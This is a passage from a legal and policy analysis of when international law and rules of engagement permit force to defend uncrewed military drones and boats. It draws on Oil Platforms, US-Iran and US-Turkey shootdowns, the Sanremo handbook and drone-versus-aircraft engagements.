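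The court applied that standard closely. It noted that the United States had repeatedly complained to Iran about mines and attacks on shipping, but found no evidence that it had complained about military activity on the platforms. This suggested that nobody had thought attacking the platforms was necessary. One platform was not in the original plan, and American forces hit it as a "target of opportunity". A government that wants to bomb a radar station after losing a drone would likewise be asked whether it had ever complained about that station and whether the station had anything to do with the loss.

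Return fire meets the timing requirement most easily, because a diplomatic protest would come too late to stop a missile already in the air. There may still be alternatives, such as jamming the missile or turning away. An unmanned platform arguably has one that a crewed aircraft lacks, which is to accept the loss and claim compensation. It would be wrong to ask this of a pilot, but for a drone, compensation is at least a reasonable form of redress. However, the manual does not say that a state must let an attacker destroy its property whenever it could claim compensation afterward.

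Once the drone has been destroyed, force can be lawful only if it prevents another attack. The Just Security backgrounder on the American talk of retaliation in 2019 states that tit-for-tat force is unlawful. Iran took an even narrower view of timing in *Oil Platforms*, arguing that self-defense is limited to an "on-the-spot reaction". The case for force can also be weakened if a less violent option is available. US Cyber Command reportedly disrupted Iranian missile control systems after the 2019 shootdown. If that operation fell short of a use of force and would have been enough to prevent another attack, the planned missile strikes were unnecessary.

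Governments that want to strike later therefore argue that the attack belongs to a series. Under the Pentagon's manual, a state may use force after an attack that is "part of an ongoing pattern of attacks" if force is reasonably necessary to discourage more. This is sensible, because a state that has lost three drones on the same route in a week has good reason to expect a fourth attack and should not have to wait for it.

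A series of attacks is hard to prove. In *Oil Platforms*, the United States relied on the attack on the Sea Isle City, several minings and shots at its helicopters. The court discounted nearly all of these incidents. The Texaco Caribbean was American-owned but did not fly the American flag, so mining it was not in itself an attack on the United States. The court found no persuasive evidence of the shots at the helicopters, or that any particular mine was meant for an American ship. Even if Iran had been responsible for every incident, the court did not think that together they amounted to an armed attack.

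Later American claims have relied on a longer history. Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law*, which defends the US use of force against Iran, cites a series of letters that the United States had sent to the Security Council since 2021. Such letters show that a government has asserted self-defense before, but not that another attack is coming. To show that, a drone's owner would need evidence such as intercepted orders, a public threat, or a battery that has fired repeatedly and is still in place.

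### How much force is proportionate

President Trump said he cancelled the 2019 strikes because 150 deaths were "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone", in a tweet reproduced in Truthdig's *Iran Had Every Right to Shoot Down That Drone*. The Just Security backgrounder calls this wrong as a statement of the law of self-defense, because the proportionality test does not weigh one side's losses against the other's. The test limits a state to the force required to repel the attack and restore its security, which may be more or less than the attacker used.

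On this reading, a state that suffered no casualties is not limited in how many enemy deaths its response may cause by that fact alone. Destroying a launcher that is about to fire on a second drone could be proportionate even if the launcher's crew dies. A response that kills no one could still be disproportionate, for example if it bombs an empty naval depot that had no part in the attacks.

The court's reasoning fits less easily with such a clear distinction. It found that the American operation of April 1988 was disproportionate as a response to the mining of one warship, "severely damaged but not sunk, and without loss of life". The judges probably mentioned the lack of deaths because it mattered to their assessment. Iran first argued for measuring force against the needs of defense, and later for measuring it against the size of the original attack.

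The absence of a crew matters to proportionality under the court's approach. Under the American approach it matters only indirectly, because less force is usually enough to counter a threat to a machine. Neither approach requires a president to use all the force the law allows, so Trump's reasoning may have been legally weak and still a good reason to stop.

### Mistakes and stray weapons

After a Russian drone struck an apartment building in Galati, in eastern Romania, van Benthem and Schmitt (2026) asked in *Drones Over Europe* whether a state can breach the ban on force unintentionally. Ukrainian electronic defenses sometimes deflect Russian drones aimed at Ukraine toward neighboring countries, and Russian jamming sometimes diverts Ukrainian weapons toward the Baltic states.

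The UN Charter doesn't clearly settle whether a use of force must be intentional. Its ban on force "against" another state suggests that the force must be directed at that state. The diplomats who drafted the UN's definition of aggression wanted to exclude accidents, but some governments have condemned unintended force as a violation. Van Benthem and Schmitt lean toward requiring intent, but leave open whether recklessness or even negligence might be enough. They worry that if foreseeing the risk were enough, every Russian drone launch near a border might count as force against the neighboring country, because Russia knows that jamming diverts its drones.

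Governments have reacted cautiously. Romania's military told the public that the Galati strike was not an attack on the country. When a Ukrainian air defense missile came down in Poland in 2022, NATO's secretary-general said this was not Ukraine's fault and held Russia responsible for the war that led to it. Officials generally speak of airspace violations and provocations rather than uses of force. They may be stating a legal view, or they may just want to stay out of the war. Even if an incident is not a use of force, Russia can still owe reparations under other rules.

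van Benthem and Schmitt do not decide whether a state may defend itself against force that nobody intended. Others have taken positions on armed attacks. The Israeli scholar Yoram Dinstein held that an armed attack must be deliberate. Taft replied to *Oil Platforms* that a state has as much need to defend itself from indiscriminate attacks as from targeted ones. For the person under a falling drone, Taft is surely right. A state should be able to stop the weapon whatever its operator meant, and stopping it need not involve hitting the operator's country.

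A battery commander who deliberately fires on a drone, wrongly believing that it is in national airspace, makes a different kind of mistake, one of fact. Schmitt, in a passage that Biggerstaff quotes about the Russian interception that destroyed a US drone over the Black Sea in March 2023, wrote that it is easier to argue that an act is a use of force when it was reckless than when it was based on a mistake of fact, even a reasonable one.

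The mistake probably matters most to the drone's owner when deciding whether force is necessary. If the battery fired because of a faulty map or a bad radar reading, a phone call may be enough to prevent another shot. A retaliatory strike would not correct the error, and it would give the other side a real reason to shoot.

### The Turkish drone over Syria

In October 2023 the United States shot down a Turkish drone in northern Syria. Turkish drones had bombed Kurdish forces there, inside a zone that the US military had declared restricted, close enough that American troops took shelter in bunkers. The drones left, and then one came back and flew directly toward the Americans. According to Biggerstaff, US officers called the Turkish military a dozen times, gave their location, and warned that they would act in self-defense if the drone did not leave. The exchange lasted about ten minutes.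 An F-16 fighter destroyed the drone once it was within 550 yards of the troops.

Destroying an ally's military aircraft was a use of force, so the United States needed a justification even though the aircraft had no pilot. Its justification was the danger to people on the ground. A strike by an armed drone would probably have killed soldiers, so it could count as an armed attack on either the court's view or the American one. Daniel Webster, as US secretary of state in the 19th century, had required a threat to be "instant, overwhelming", with no time to deliberate. A missile-armed drone 550 yards away comes close to meeting even that standard. The Americans also shot down only the drone and did not attack the Turkish base or operators behind it.

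Armed forces in a conflict may declare warning zones around their units, but the same rules on force apply inside and outside them. Entering a zone after repeated warnings is only evidence of hostile intent, so a navy that declares a zone around a patrolling unmanned boat may not use force against a vessel merely for entering it.

Intent is the weak point in the American case. After talking to Turkish officials, the Pentagon said it had no indication that Turkey was deliberately targeting US forces. Biggerstaff argues that the shootdown should be judged by what the troops genuinely and reasonably believed at the time, and considers the drone's behavior reckless at best. That standard is sensible for people who have seconds to act, but it is easier to meet than the "strict and objective" one in *Oil Platforms*. Biggerstaff concludes that the shootdown was lawful but concedes that the opposite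 conclusion would not be unreasonable.

Under the American theory, any illegal use of force can trigger the right of self-defense. If shooting down the Turkish drone had been unlawful, Turkey could therefore have claimed a right to respond with force, even though it had lost only one drone. It would still have had to show that force was necessary, which would have been hard because the Americans had no evident plan to shoot at another.

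The case for self-defense also depends heavily on whether people are at risk. If an unmanned vehicle had been there instead of the soldiers, with nobody nearby, the approaching drone would have threatened only equipment. The F-16's shot would still have killed no one and been limited to the source of the danger. But the claim that Turkey was about to commit an armed attack would have rested only on a threat to property, and far fewer lawyers outside the United States would have accepted it.

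### Armed conflicts and ceasefires

Most of this analysis does not apply between states at war, because an enemy drone and the battery shooting at it are both already lawful targets. Each side must still take precautions and respect the limits on harm to civilians.

Even minor skirmishes between armed forces are enough to start an international armed conflict, according to the Red Cross commentary on the Geneva Conventions, which legal consultant Olivia Flasch cites in the Lieber Institute's *Revisiting Application of Jus ad Bellum during an Ongoing International Armed Conflict* (2026). The Just Security backgrounder accordingly concludes that the 2019 drone shootdown started an armed conflict between Iran and the United States.

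This produces a loophole, because the downing of one drone may be too minor to justify self-defense but enough to begin a conflict, and the drone's owner might then say that it no longer needs a self-defense argument. According to a separate Just Security analysis, whether a state's actions have started a conflict has no bearing on whether the resort to force was lawful. But lawyers disagree about how long the law of self-defense keeps applying after the first shots.

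On the traditional view, which Dinstein held, the law governing resort to force (jus ad bellum) stops applying once a conflict is firmly established. Critics such as Marko Milanović and Christopher Greenwood would apply it again after a major escalation, and Milanović would also do so when an aggressor's attacks recede. Flasch defends the traditional view. She acknowledges the loophole that a minor clash could free a state from this law, but doubts that it matters much, since governments seldom want to call a minor clash a war. Her main concern is that the critics' approach would require commanders in the field to decide a question of national policy before every strike. She also asks how long a pause would have to last before the parties needed a new justification for force, and warns that the victim of an invasion could become the "aggressor" by fighting on after a lull.

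These objections are good ones for a war like the one in Ukraine, but less persuasive for a strike that a government orders during a truce, a day after losing a drone. Senior officials make that decision with lawyers at hand, so junior officers don't have to interpret the Charter.

Ceasefires complicate the distinction because they usually suspend a conflict without ending it. A conflict ends with a "general close of military operations", which Milanović takes to mean that the fighting has no real likelihood of resuming. Troops on alert and threats of renewed strikes suggest that the conflict continues. On the traditional view, the United States and Iran could therefore have kept attacking each other's forces during their 2026 ceasefire without invoking Article 51, regardless of the truce's terms.

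Neither government talked as if that were true. In late May the US military bombed Iranian missile sites, as well as boats that it said were trying to lay mines, and described the strikes as self-defense (Ceder, 2026, *US launches ‘self-defense’ strikes against Iran amid ongoing ceasefire*). When Iran shot down the MQ-1 days later, The New Region reported that the Revolutionary Guards said the drone had been in Iranian territorial waters, which contradicted CENTCOM's account. In open war the location would hardly have mattered, since Iran could lawfully have shot the drone down in either place. Both sides apparently wanted a justification that would also hold in peacetime, perhaps because it let them use force while maintaining that the truce was still in effect.

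On June 26 the United States struck missile and drone sites and coastal radars in Iran after a drone attack on a cargo ship the day before. CBS News' *U.S. strikes targets in Iran after Iranian drone attack on cargo ship* reported that these were the first American strikes since the two countries had formally extended the ceasefire a week earlier. Trump said that the attack on the ship had violated the ceasefire. An Iranian parliamentary official replied that it was "ceasefire management", according to *US strikes Iran in response to drone attack* (Binkley and Gambrell, 2026).

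A breach of a truce and an armed attack are separate matters. If the conflict had ended, the strikes would have required either an attack on the United States or a request for help from a state that had been attacked. An attack on a merchant ship under another flag would not count as an attack on the United States. If the conflict was still going on, the traditional view required neither. Governments gain considerable freedom by leaving it unclear whether a conflict has ended. The Jewish Virtual Library text defends the wider US campaign both as self-defense and as potentially part of a conflict already under way. A contributor to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law criticizes the second argument when others make it for Israel, because it leaves out the Charter's ban on force.

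### A drone over international waters

Suppose two states are at peace, and one state's navy flies an unarmed surveillance drone 20 nautical miles off the other's coast. A coastal battery orders the drone away by radio, tracks it with a fire-control radar and launches a missile. One of the navy's destroyers is close enough to shoot down the missile or hit the battery.

While the battery is only tracking the drone, nobody has used force. The drone can turn away, losing some surveillance, and the destroyer can jam the radar. A government that fired at the radar then would have to claim that an armed attack was imminent, even though it stood to lose one aircraft and had a way to avoid losing it. That claim would be unlikely to succeed under the court's approach. It could succeed under the American approach if there were good evidence that a launch was imminent.

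The launch is an unlawful use of force, because the drone is eight miles outside national airspace. Shooting down the missile is easy to defend in practice, because it ends the attack, harms nobody and destroys only a weapon that the coastal state had already fired. Someone who follows the court strictly might still say that the drone's owner has suffered no armed attack, but the coastal state would probably win little sympathy with that complaint.

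The two views differ most on whether the destroyer may strike the battery. Under the court's test, it would be killing people over a property loss that probably falls short of an armed attack. Under the American test, it could fire if destroying the battery would stop the missile, or if a second launch was imminent and jamming or retreat wouldn't prevent it. If the missile steers itself and the battery has nothing left to fire, the strike would protect nothing, so the American argument would also fail for lack of necessity.

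If the missile hits the drone, the owner can publish the drone's track, protest, demand compensation and take countermeasures. Any later strike requires evidence that more attacks are coming and has to be aimed at whatever would carry them out. Before doing any of this, the owner should check its own navigation. If the drone had drifted to within 11 miles of the coast without permission, the coastal state may have been entitled to shoot it down, in which case the owner would have no self-defense claim.

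The position changes if the navy has a crewed patrol aircraft due on the same route and the battery's commander has announced that the battery will fire on the next intruder too. Lives are then at stake, and an attack on the patrol aircraft could much more plausibly be called an armed attack. The navy would still have to consider delaying the flight or getting the order withdrawn. But if the battery prepared to fire on the aircraft anyway, the case for destroying the battery would rest on protecting the crew, and the loss of the drone would be evidence that the threat was serious.

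## How rules of engagement turn an attack into permission to fire

A drone operator who sees a missile launch has no time to work out whether the attack is grave enough for Article 51, so the operator follows orders written in advance. For American forces abroad, the basic orders are the Standing Rules of Engagement, which the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued in June 2005 as Instruction 3121.01B. They apply to routine patrols as well as to war. The Department of Defense blacked out many passages before releasing the rules in 2023, but left the main self-defense procedure readable.

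### The American procedure

A commander first decides whether someone has committed a hostile act or shown hostile intent. Under the plain wording of the rules, shooting at a drone on a surveillance flight is a hostile act because it directly impedes the mission.

Hostile intent requires an imminent threat, but under these rules imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous". People at any level of command may make that judgment, using all the facts they know at the time. The instruction says that no list of actions can define hostile intent in every case. It gives examples, but the Pentagon blacked out the ones for surface-to-air threats. Those examples would probably show how much weight American forces give to a fire-control radar.

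The commander then tries to de-escalate by warning the other side and letting it withdraw. The commander has time for this when a radar has been tracking a drone for ten minutes, but not when a missile is already in flight.

If the threat continues, the commander may use necessary and proportionate force. Necessity is easier to establish here than in the law of national self-defense, because a hostile act or hostile intent is enough, and the commander doesn't have to show that a protest or a retreat would fail. Necessity lasts as long as the hostile act or intent continues. Proportionate force means enough to respond "decisively", but no more than the situation requires. The commander may also pursue attackers who keep attacking or threatening to.

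Almost everything therefore depends on the judgment about intent. A commander who concludes that a radar crew is about to fire has also established necessity, and only has to decide whether there is time for a warning and how much force to use. This makes sense when the threatened platform has people aboard, because a separate test of necessity would delay the response by seconds. When the platform is a drone, the commander still skips the question of whether the threat is worth answering with force at all, even though this is where the absence of a crew matters most.

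### Who is the unit?

The rules describe unit self-defense as a commander's "inherent right and obligation", but it is unclear from the released text whether a drone is part of a unit.

If the unit is the operator and the operator's colleagues in a distant building, an attack on the drone is not an attack on the unit. If the drone is itself a unit, as a Navy ship is, the word "obligation" becomes awkward. A navy might send a cheap drone somewhere dangerous because it is willing to lose it, and the drone's commander would then be obliged to fight for it. A destroyer captain could also defend a drone flying close to the ship as one of the friendly forces nearby, but that reading doesn't help a drone that is alone, since its operator may be on another continent.

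An obligation to defend does not necessarily require shooting, because the instruction allows "all appropriate actions" in self-defense, which can include turning a drone around.

The answer also depends on the legal basis for unit self-defense. Gaston (2019), in *War Powers far from a Hot Battlefield*, sets out three theories that the legal scholar Hans Boddens Hosang identified. Unit self-defense might rest on each soldier's right under domestic criminal law, on the right to life, or on the state's own right to defend itself. The first two protect people, so they offer little basis for defending an empty drone. The third offers a stronger basis because the drone belongs to the state. American forces generally accept the third theory, while most European NATO members rely on domestic law and treat force as a last resort. On a joint patrol, an American officer might therefore feel entitled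 to defend a drone that a European colleague would have to leave undefended.

Under the American rules, the absence of a crew is relevant when a drone is the target. Before firing at an airborne object in self-defense, US forces should consider whether it is an aircraft or an unmanned aerial vehicle. The readable text of the rules has no matching instruction for a drone that US forces are trying to protect. The closest provisions concern satellites and lost property.

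The rules let commanders move or switch off the satellites they control, and make the head of US Strategic Command responsible for protecting designated satellites. US forces should also, as far as practicable, avoid defensive operations in space that could escalate hostilities. The general self-defense procedure calls for warnings but contains no comparable instruction. So for one kind of uncrewed platform, the Pentagon had already given local commanders the passive measures and put a senior headquarters in charge of other protective measures. This precedent is limited because satellites are few and expensive, and an attack on some of them could affect nuclear warning.

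The property rules cover US government wreckage, debris and equipment at sea, which the United States does not treat as abandoned unless the owner explicitly gives it up. Foreign forces commit a hostile act if they use force to disrupt the American recovery of property that is vital to national security or that the government has specified. US forces may respond with proportionate measures to prevent the disruption or a seizure. If a foreign crew is already collecting the property, the American commander on the scene is to tell them to stop and insist that they return it. If they keep it, the commander is to ask for it back, report to higher authority and request guidance. The Pentagon blacked out some of the steps, which may include force. The readable steps resemble the Bowditch crew's response to the loss of their glider in 2016.

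### The Sanremo menu

The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) provides a menu of model rules. Its four drafters came from the British, Canadian, Australian and US armed forces, but it does not state any government's position.

An American commander may use any lawful weapon or tactic unless an order restricts it. Under the handbook, by contrast, a commander who finds no rule on a subject must assume that there is no authority beyond individual and unit self-defense. The handbook's test of necessity is also stricter, allowing force only if the alternatives have failed, do not exist or would not be enough. This could rule out a strike by a drone that can leave, even if the American procedure would allow it.

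The handbook's glossary includes property in its definition of self-defense, but under its model rules, using deadly force to defend property counts as self-defense only if damage to the property is likely to create an imminent threat to life. A drone watching for ambushes ahead of a convoy might meet that condition. A drone mapping the seabed would not, so a government that wanted to protect it with force would have to choose a different rule. The available rules range from banning the use of force to protect property to allowing non-deadly or deadly force, and a government can limit them to property it names as vital or essential to the mission.

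Other rules cover preventing the boarding or seizure of ships and aircraft, and recovering property after a seizure. A government could therefore let its sailors use non-deadly force to keep people off an unmanned boat, but forbid them to use any force to get the boat back. Cole and colleagues note that some countries' laws restrict deadly force in defense of property, so members of a multinational fleet might well choose different options.

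Even if both sides follow the handbook, one could misread the other's use of radar. The handbook lists illuminating a target with radar as a possible sign of hostile intent. But it also lists illuminating an approaching force with fire-control radar as a way to find out what that force intends, and one model rule permits it as a warning. A battery crew could illuminate a drone as a warning to leave, and the drone's operator could conclude that the crew was about to fire.

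NATO's definition of "imminent" is narrower than the American one. According to Corn, its rules define the word as "manifest, instant, and overwhelming". In Afghanistan, NATO forces could receive separate authority to attack people who showed hostile intent even when no attack was imminent, but this was offensive authority for the mission, not self-defense. Gaston cites NATO guidance that lists coming within weapons range and shadowing a force as examples of hostile intent. Surveillance drones routinely do both, so a fleet that applied these examples mechanically might regard a drone as the aggressor.

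### How the authority widened

Corn, a US Army lawyer, traces the American rules to naval rules of 1981, which were meant mainly to protect aircraft carrier groups from a surprise Soviet attack. They also had to keep a captain from overreacting to a minor provocation and starting a world war. A 1986 version gave naval forces standing authority to act against an imminent attack. The Joint Chiefs revised it in 1988 after two opposite failures in the Persian Gulf. In 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. Investigators found that the rules had allowed the ship to defend itself. A year later the USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking aircraft and shot it down, killing 290 people. The current type of standing rules, which covers all US forces, dates from 1994.

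Corn objects that the standing rules put national, unit and individual self-defense on the same legal basis. He accepts that an attack on a warship can reasonably be treated as an attack on the country. But he argues that a platoon guarding food aid is not exercising the United States' right of self-defense under Article 51 when it fires back at bandits. In his view, soldiers use force as agents of the state, so the state decides how much authority they have. He rejects the common belief that each soldier or commander has a natural right of self-defense that overrides orders.

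On this view, an operator has no inherent right of self-defense that orders cannot limit, so a government can give crews more authority to fire than it gives drone operators. Corn would base the rules for individuals and small units on domestic law and human rights law. The UN principles on police use of firearms, one of the standards in that area, allow their use when "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". By that standard, the loss of a drone would not justify killing a radar crew. But a drone doesn't fully match either of Corn's examples. Like a warship, it belongs to the state and its attacker is usually another state, while the damage may be closer to that of a skirmish over food aid.

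Gaston describes how unit self-defense has expanded since 2001, drawing on more than 75 interviews with commanders, military lawyers and other personnel. In Iraq and Afghanistan, US forces treated digging, running from the scene of an attack, and using a phone near a convoy as signs of hostile intent. A former military lawyer summed up the practice as "if you're convinced they're a threat, then it's imminent". Some threats counted as imminent might have been a month or more away.

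The practice then spread beyond those wars. In March 2016, American drones and jets killed an estimated 150 fighters of the militant group al-Shabab at a training camp in Somalia, and the Pentagon said the strike defended American and partner forces. In June 2017, the United States gave a similar reason for attacking an armed Iranian drone and a Syrian fighter jet. Gaston warns that this reading of self-defense makes it easier for a president to start fighting without Congress's approval and could lower the threshold for national self-defense.

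Most of this evidence comes from wars against insurgents who hid among civilians, and commanders may be more careful around another state's navy. The Syrian case suggests that this caution has limits, since the jet belonged to a government. Troops also seem to carry habits from one deployment to the next. Corn reports that soldiers who went to Haiti for disaster relief in 2010 arrived with an overly aggressive idea of self-defense from their recent deployments in Afghanistan.

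He also describes "baited self-defense", in which units drew insurgents into attacking them so that they could respond. A commander who uses a foot patrol as bait puts soldiers in danger, which is a strong reason not to do it, but that reason doesn't apply to a drone. A commander who wanted to destroy a coastal battery could fly a drone past it until its crew switched on a radar that the rules of engagement treat as grounds to fire. Even if no commander ever did this, a battery's crew might suspect that any drone that kept coming back was bait.

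### Four possible rules

A government that wants to answer Lin's question in its orders has roughly four options.

Rules of engagement could give unmanned platforms the same self-defense authority as crewed ones. The main attraction is that commanders would have only one rule to remember. In a mixed formation, a radar can switch from a drone to a crewed aircraft in a moment, and a pilot who has to check which one it is tracking may respond too late. The American instruction calls for rules and training that avoid "any hesitation" about force. Equal authority would also show opponents that attacking an unmanned platform could draw the same response as attacking a crewed one.

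Hesitating does much less harm when nobody is aboard. Giving officers the same authority to defend unmanned platforms as crewed ones would let a junior officer kill foreign soldiers to save equipment, before the government had considered whether it wanted a fight. Supporters of equal authority can reply that permission to fire is not an order, and that sensible commanders will hold back, as some surely will. But under the rules, self-defense is also an obligation, and an officer who lost an expensive aircraft without firing would probably have to explain why.

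A narrower rule would allow force against an attacker only to protect people or property that the government had designated in advance. In other cases, the platform could still take evasive action, issue warnings, use jamming or shoot down a missile. American forces already follow a similar rule on US territory and at their bases, where they may use deadly force to prevent the theft or sabotage of assets vital to national security or of "inherently dangerous" property such as missiles and explosives, and to prevent the sabotage of critical infrastructure. The rules tie each category to a danger to life. Similarly, under international criminal law, a person accused of a war crime can plead defense of property only if the property was essential to someone's survival or to a military mission.

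An armed drone might count as inherently dangerous, because whoever captured it intact would have its missiles. That would justify stopping a capture, but not retaliating for a shootdown that left only wreckage. The bigger worry is that designation could spread to every drone. Requiring a senior official to approve each type would help, and the American rules already reserve the designation of vital assets for the president or, abroad, the secretary of defense. Stopping commanders from stretching the idea of protecting people is harder. They could argue that a battery that threatens a drone today might threaten a pilot next week, and Gaston's interviews show how easily a threat that far off can be called imminent.

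A defense-only rule would go further and bar the platform, or anyone acting for it, from striking the attacker. The platform could still evade attacks, issue warnings, use jamming and destroy incoming weapons. Mistakes would be easier to undo. If the platform mistook a radar crew's training for an attack, a few minutes of jamming would do the crew no lasting harm.

Many small drones cannot carry a jammer or an interceptor, so a defense-only rule may let them do little more than flee. A battery with plenty of missiles can also keep firing until one gets past a platform's defenses. Jamming can look like the start of an air raid, since air forces jam radars before bombing them. A supporter of the rule would have to accept losing some platforms, which seems reasonable for a cheap surveillance boat but much less so for an aircraft that took years to build.

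Finally, a government could withhold standing authority and decide on force separately for each mission. According to the *Operational Law Handbook 2020*, rules of engagement make sure that commanders carry out national policy, particularly when they may be unable to reach higher authority. The best argument for deciding mission by mission is that a remote operator normally can reach it, having a working link to the platform and a telephone on the desk. The Sanremo handbook offers a method in which a government approves a rule in advance but a named senior commander keeps it dormant until a message activates it. The American instruction includes similar sample messages. In one, US forces watch a fictional country's troops and warn them off by "all means short of armed force".

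Mission orders need not be restrictive. For a single dangerous flight, a government could let the operator fire on any radar that locks onto the drone. But if the orders don't cover a situation, the operator won't have time to get a minister's approval while a missile is in flight, and an opponent who jams the control link may cut the operator off from the drone just when it is attacked. The United States would also have to amend its standing rules, under which unit commanders "always retain" their right of self-defense. If a drone is part of the unit, a mission order can't take away the authority to defend it.

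### Harassment, secrets and cost

Deterrence is the usual reason for giving drones more authority, but return fire can deter only opponents who expect it. The United States keeps the details of its rules secret, including the signs of hostile intent that would matter most to a radar crew. Secret permission to fire may still save a drone, but to deter attacks, a government would have to announce its policy, and it would then be under pressure to act on it whenever somebody tested it.

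Much harassment is also far less serious than a missile attack. Crews fly too close, block a boat's path or tow it away, and shooting them would be disproportionate. The Sanremo handbook has a more suitable rule, which permits a force to harass its opponent "to a similar extent and, in a similar fashion" to the harassment it has received. A navy could follow an opponent's drones as closely as the opponent had followed its own. This could easily become a tiresome contest, but neither side would have to kill anyone.

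Protecting sensitive technology is a good reason to use force in some situations, but not in the one Lin describes. Once a missile hits a drone, destroying the radar does not protect the parts that fall into the sea. Encryption, a command that erases the drone's memory, and getting to the wreckage first all help. The American rules on lost property reflect this by authorizing force to protect the recovery of specified equipment. The argument for force is strongest when somebody is about to take a secret platform intact, since force can then prevent the loss, and it hardly applies to a Saildrone with commercial parts.

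The main argument on the other side is that losing a platform does little harm, but the purchase price is a poor measure of that harm. A cheap drone may be the only means of detecting missiles aimed at a ship, so losing it could endanger the whole crew, while an expensive drone may be on a routine flight that another aircraft can repeat the next day. A rule based on what the drone was doing at the time would, in this case, rightly give the cheap drone more protection.

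### One drone under four sets of orders

Suppose an armed drone is flying 30 nautical miles off a foreign coast in peacetime. It carries a jammer and an anti-radiation missile, and its operator is on another continent. No friendly ships or crewed aircraft are in the area, the operator's government has not designated the drone as vital property, and the orders for the flight do not mention force. A coastal fire-control radar illuminates the drone. The radar's crew ignore a radio call, and five minutes later they launch a missile. Assume the operator's government accepts the American view of the legal threshold, so that only its orders limit the operator.

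| Moment | Same authority as a crewed aircraft | People and designated property only | Defense only | Mission orders only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The radar lights up the drone | Warn if time allows, then strike the radar if an attack seems imminent | Warn, turn away or jam; no strike | Warn, turn away or jam; no strike | Warn, turn away, report and ask for instructions |
| The missile is in flight | Evade, jam or strike the battery | Evade or jam; no strike | Evade or jam; no strike | Evade; jam or strike only if a senior commander approves in time |
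| The missile misses and the radar keeps tracking | Strike the battery if another launch seems imminent | Leave, jamming if necessary | Leave, jamming if necessary | Leave and ask for instructions |
| The drone is lost, or the radar is off and the threat has ended | No further force in self-defense | No further force in self-defense | No further force in self-defense | No further force in self-defense |

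When the battery's radar comes on, the drone's operator doesn't know whether its crew are preparing to fire or giving a warning. The Sanremo handbook lists changing course and speed as one way to test intent, so the operator can turn the drone away and see what the crew do next. A pilot who did the same would risk death, while the operator risks only the aircraft, so the case for giving them equal authority to fire is weakest at this moment.

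The launch removes most of the doubt about the battery crew's intent, but a strike after it may come too late to save the drone. Both missiles have to cover the same 30 miles, so if they fly at similar speeds, the battery's missile will reach the drone before the drone's missile reaches the radar. The strike could still save the drone if the crew saw it coming and switched off the radar while their missile needed its guidance. Otherwise it would mainly prevent a second shot. Equal authority therefore protects the drone best if the operator fires before the battery does, when the operator knows least about the crew's intent.

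If the missile misses, an operator with equal authority has good evidence to expect another, because the battery's crew have fired once and are still tracking the drone. The operator could strike the battery under the American procedure without first trying to withdraw the drone, but the Sanremo test would require considering whether withdrawal was enough. It might be enough if the drone was already heading out to sea.

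Under all four rules, the operator's authority to fire ends when the threat ends, and the government decides whether to order any later strike.

Now suppose a crewed patrol plane is ten miles behind the drone and the radar turns toward it. The plane's crew may defend themselves under all four rules, because none of them limits the authority of people in danger. The rules differ on what the drone may do for the crew. The operator may fire at the radar on their behalf under equal authority or the rule that protects people. If the government relies on mission orders, the operator has to ask first. Under the defense-only rule, the operator can jam the radar but not strike it, even though the drone is closer and carries the right missile. A government that adopted the defense-only rule would probably want an exception for this case, and would then have to decide how near the plane must be for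 the exception to apply.

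## Weapons that fire back and who decides

Most unmanned aircraft and boats carry nothing that could stop an attacker, so permission to fire does not help their operators. A few have fired at crewed aircraft, and in the best-known cases a person made the decision remotely.

### The Predator and the MiG

On December 23, 2002, an Iraqi MiG-25 fighter attacked an American Predator over southern Iraq, in a no-fly zone that the United States and Britain had enforced since the early 1990s. The Predator was a slow, propeller-driven drone that a crew flew from the ground. It carried Stingers, heat-seeking missiles that soldiers usually fire from the shoulder. Both aircraft fired. The Stinger seems to have followed the hot Iraqi missile instead of the jet, and the Iraqi missile destroyed the drone. Historians usually count this as the first air combat between a drone and a crewed aircraft.

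The drone's crew on the ground decided to fire the Stinger. Its seeker then had to find the jet without their help, and it locked onto the wrong heat source. The shot was return fire because the MiG was attacking and the drone was still flying.

American press reports said that the Air Force had been using Predators as bait to draw Iraqi jets into the air, so the Stinger may also have been part of a trap. An Iraqi pilot who knew this would have had little reason to regard the missile as defensive. American and Iraqi forces had been shooting at each other in the no-fly zones for years, and if that amounted to an armed conflict, the MiG was a lawful target whether or not it had fired.

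A better missile seeker might not have protected the Predator for long. The drone flew no faster than a light aircraft, so it could not outrun a fighter, and its crew's narrow camera view made an approaching fighter hard to see.

### Ukrainian boats against aircraft

Ukraine has had more success at sea. Its military intelligence agency said that on December 31, 2024, a Magura V5, a remotely operated boat about five and a half meters long, shot down a Russian Mi-8 helicopter off Crimea. The boat fired an R-73, a Soviet-designed heat-seeking missile normally carried by fighter jets. The agency also said that in early May 2025, larger Magura boats destroyed two Su-30 fighters near the Russian port of Novorossiysk with American-designed Sidewinder missiles. Russian military bloggers acknowledged the loss of at least one of the jets.

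Remote operators steered the boats by satellite link and chose when to fire. The missiles then homed in on heat, so the division of labor between people and software was about the same as in 2002.

These shots were partly self-defense and partly ambush. Russia had been sending helicopters and jets to hunt the boats, and an operator who shoots at a helicopter that is attacking a boat is returning fire. But Ukraine also sent missile boats to sea expecting Russian aircraft to attack them. Ukraine's security service, a separate agency, reported something closer to return fire in December 2024, when machine guns on its Sea Baby boats fired at Russian helicopters that had come to destroy the boats near the Kerch Strait. The distinction doesn't affect the legality of the shots, because the two countries were at war.

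These operators didn't have to judge intent, either. Any Russian military aircraft over that part of the Black Sea was an enemy, and the Predator's crew knew that an Iraqi fighter had come to attack. A patrol boat in peacetime mostly meets fishing vessels, ferries and foreign warships that have come to observe. The Ukrainian engagements are good evidence that a small boat can hit a jet, but they don't show how well a navy's operators would choose targets in peacetime.

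### New weapons for unmanned platforms

Several armed forces are developing unmanned aircraft that can fight other aircraft. In late 2025 Turkey's Kizilelma, a jet-powered drone, shot down a target drone with a radar-guided missile. Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, developed with Australia, did the same soon afterward with an American AIM-120, in a test that also involved a crewed fighter and an early-warning aircraft. The US Air Force plans to put the AIM-120 on its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones that will accompany crewed fighters. These drones are meant mainly to attack and to protect crewed aircraft, but they could also use the missile to shoot down a fighter attacking them.

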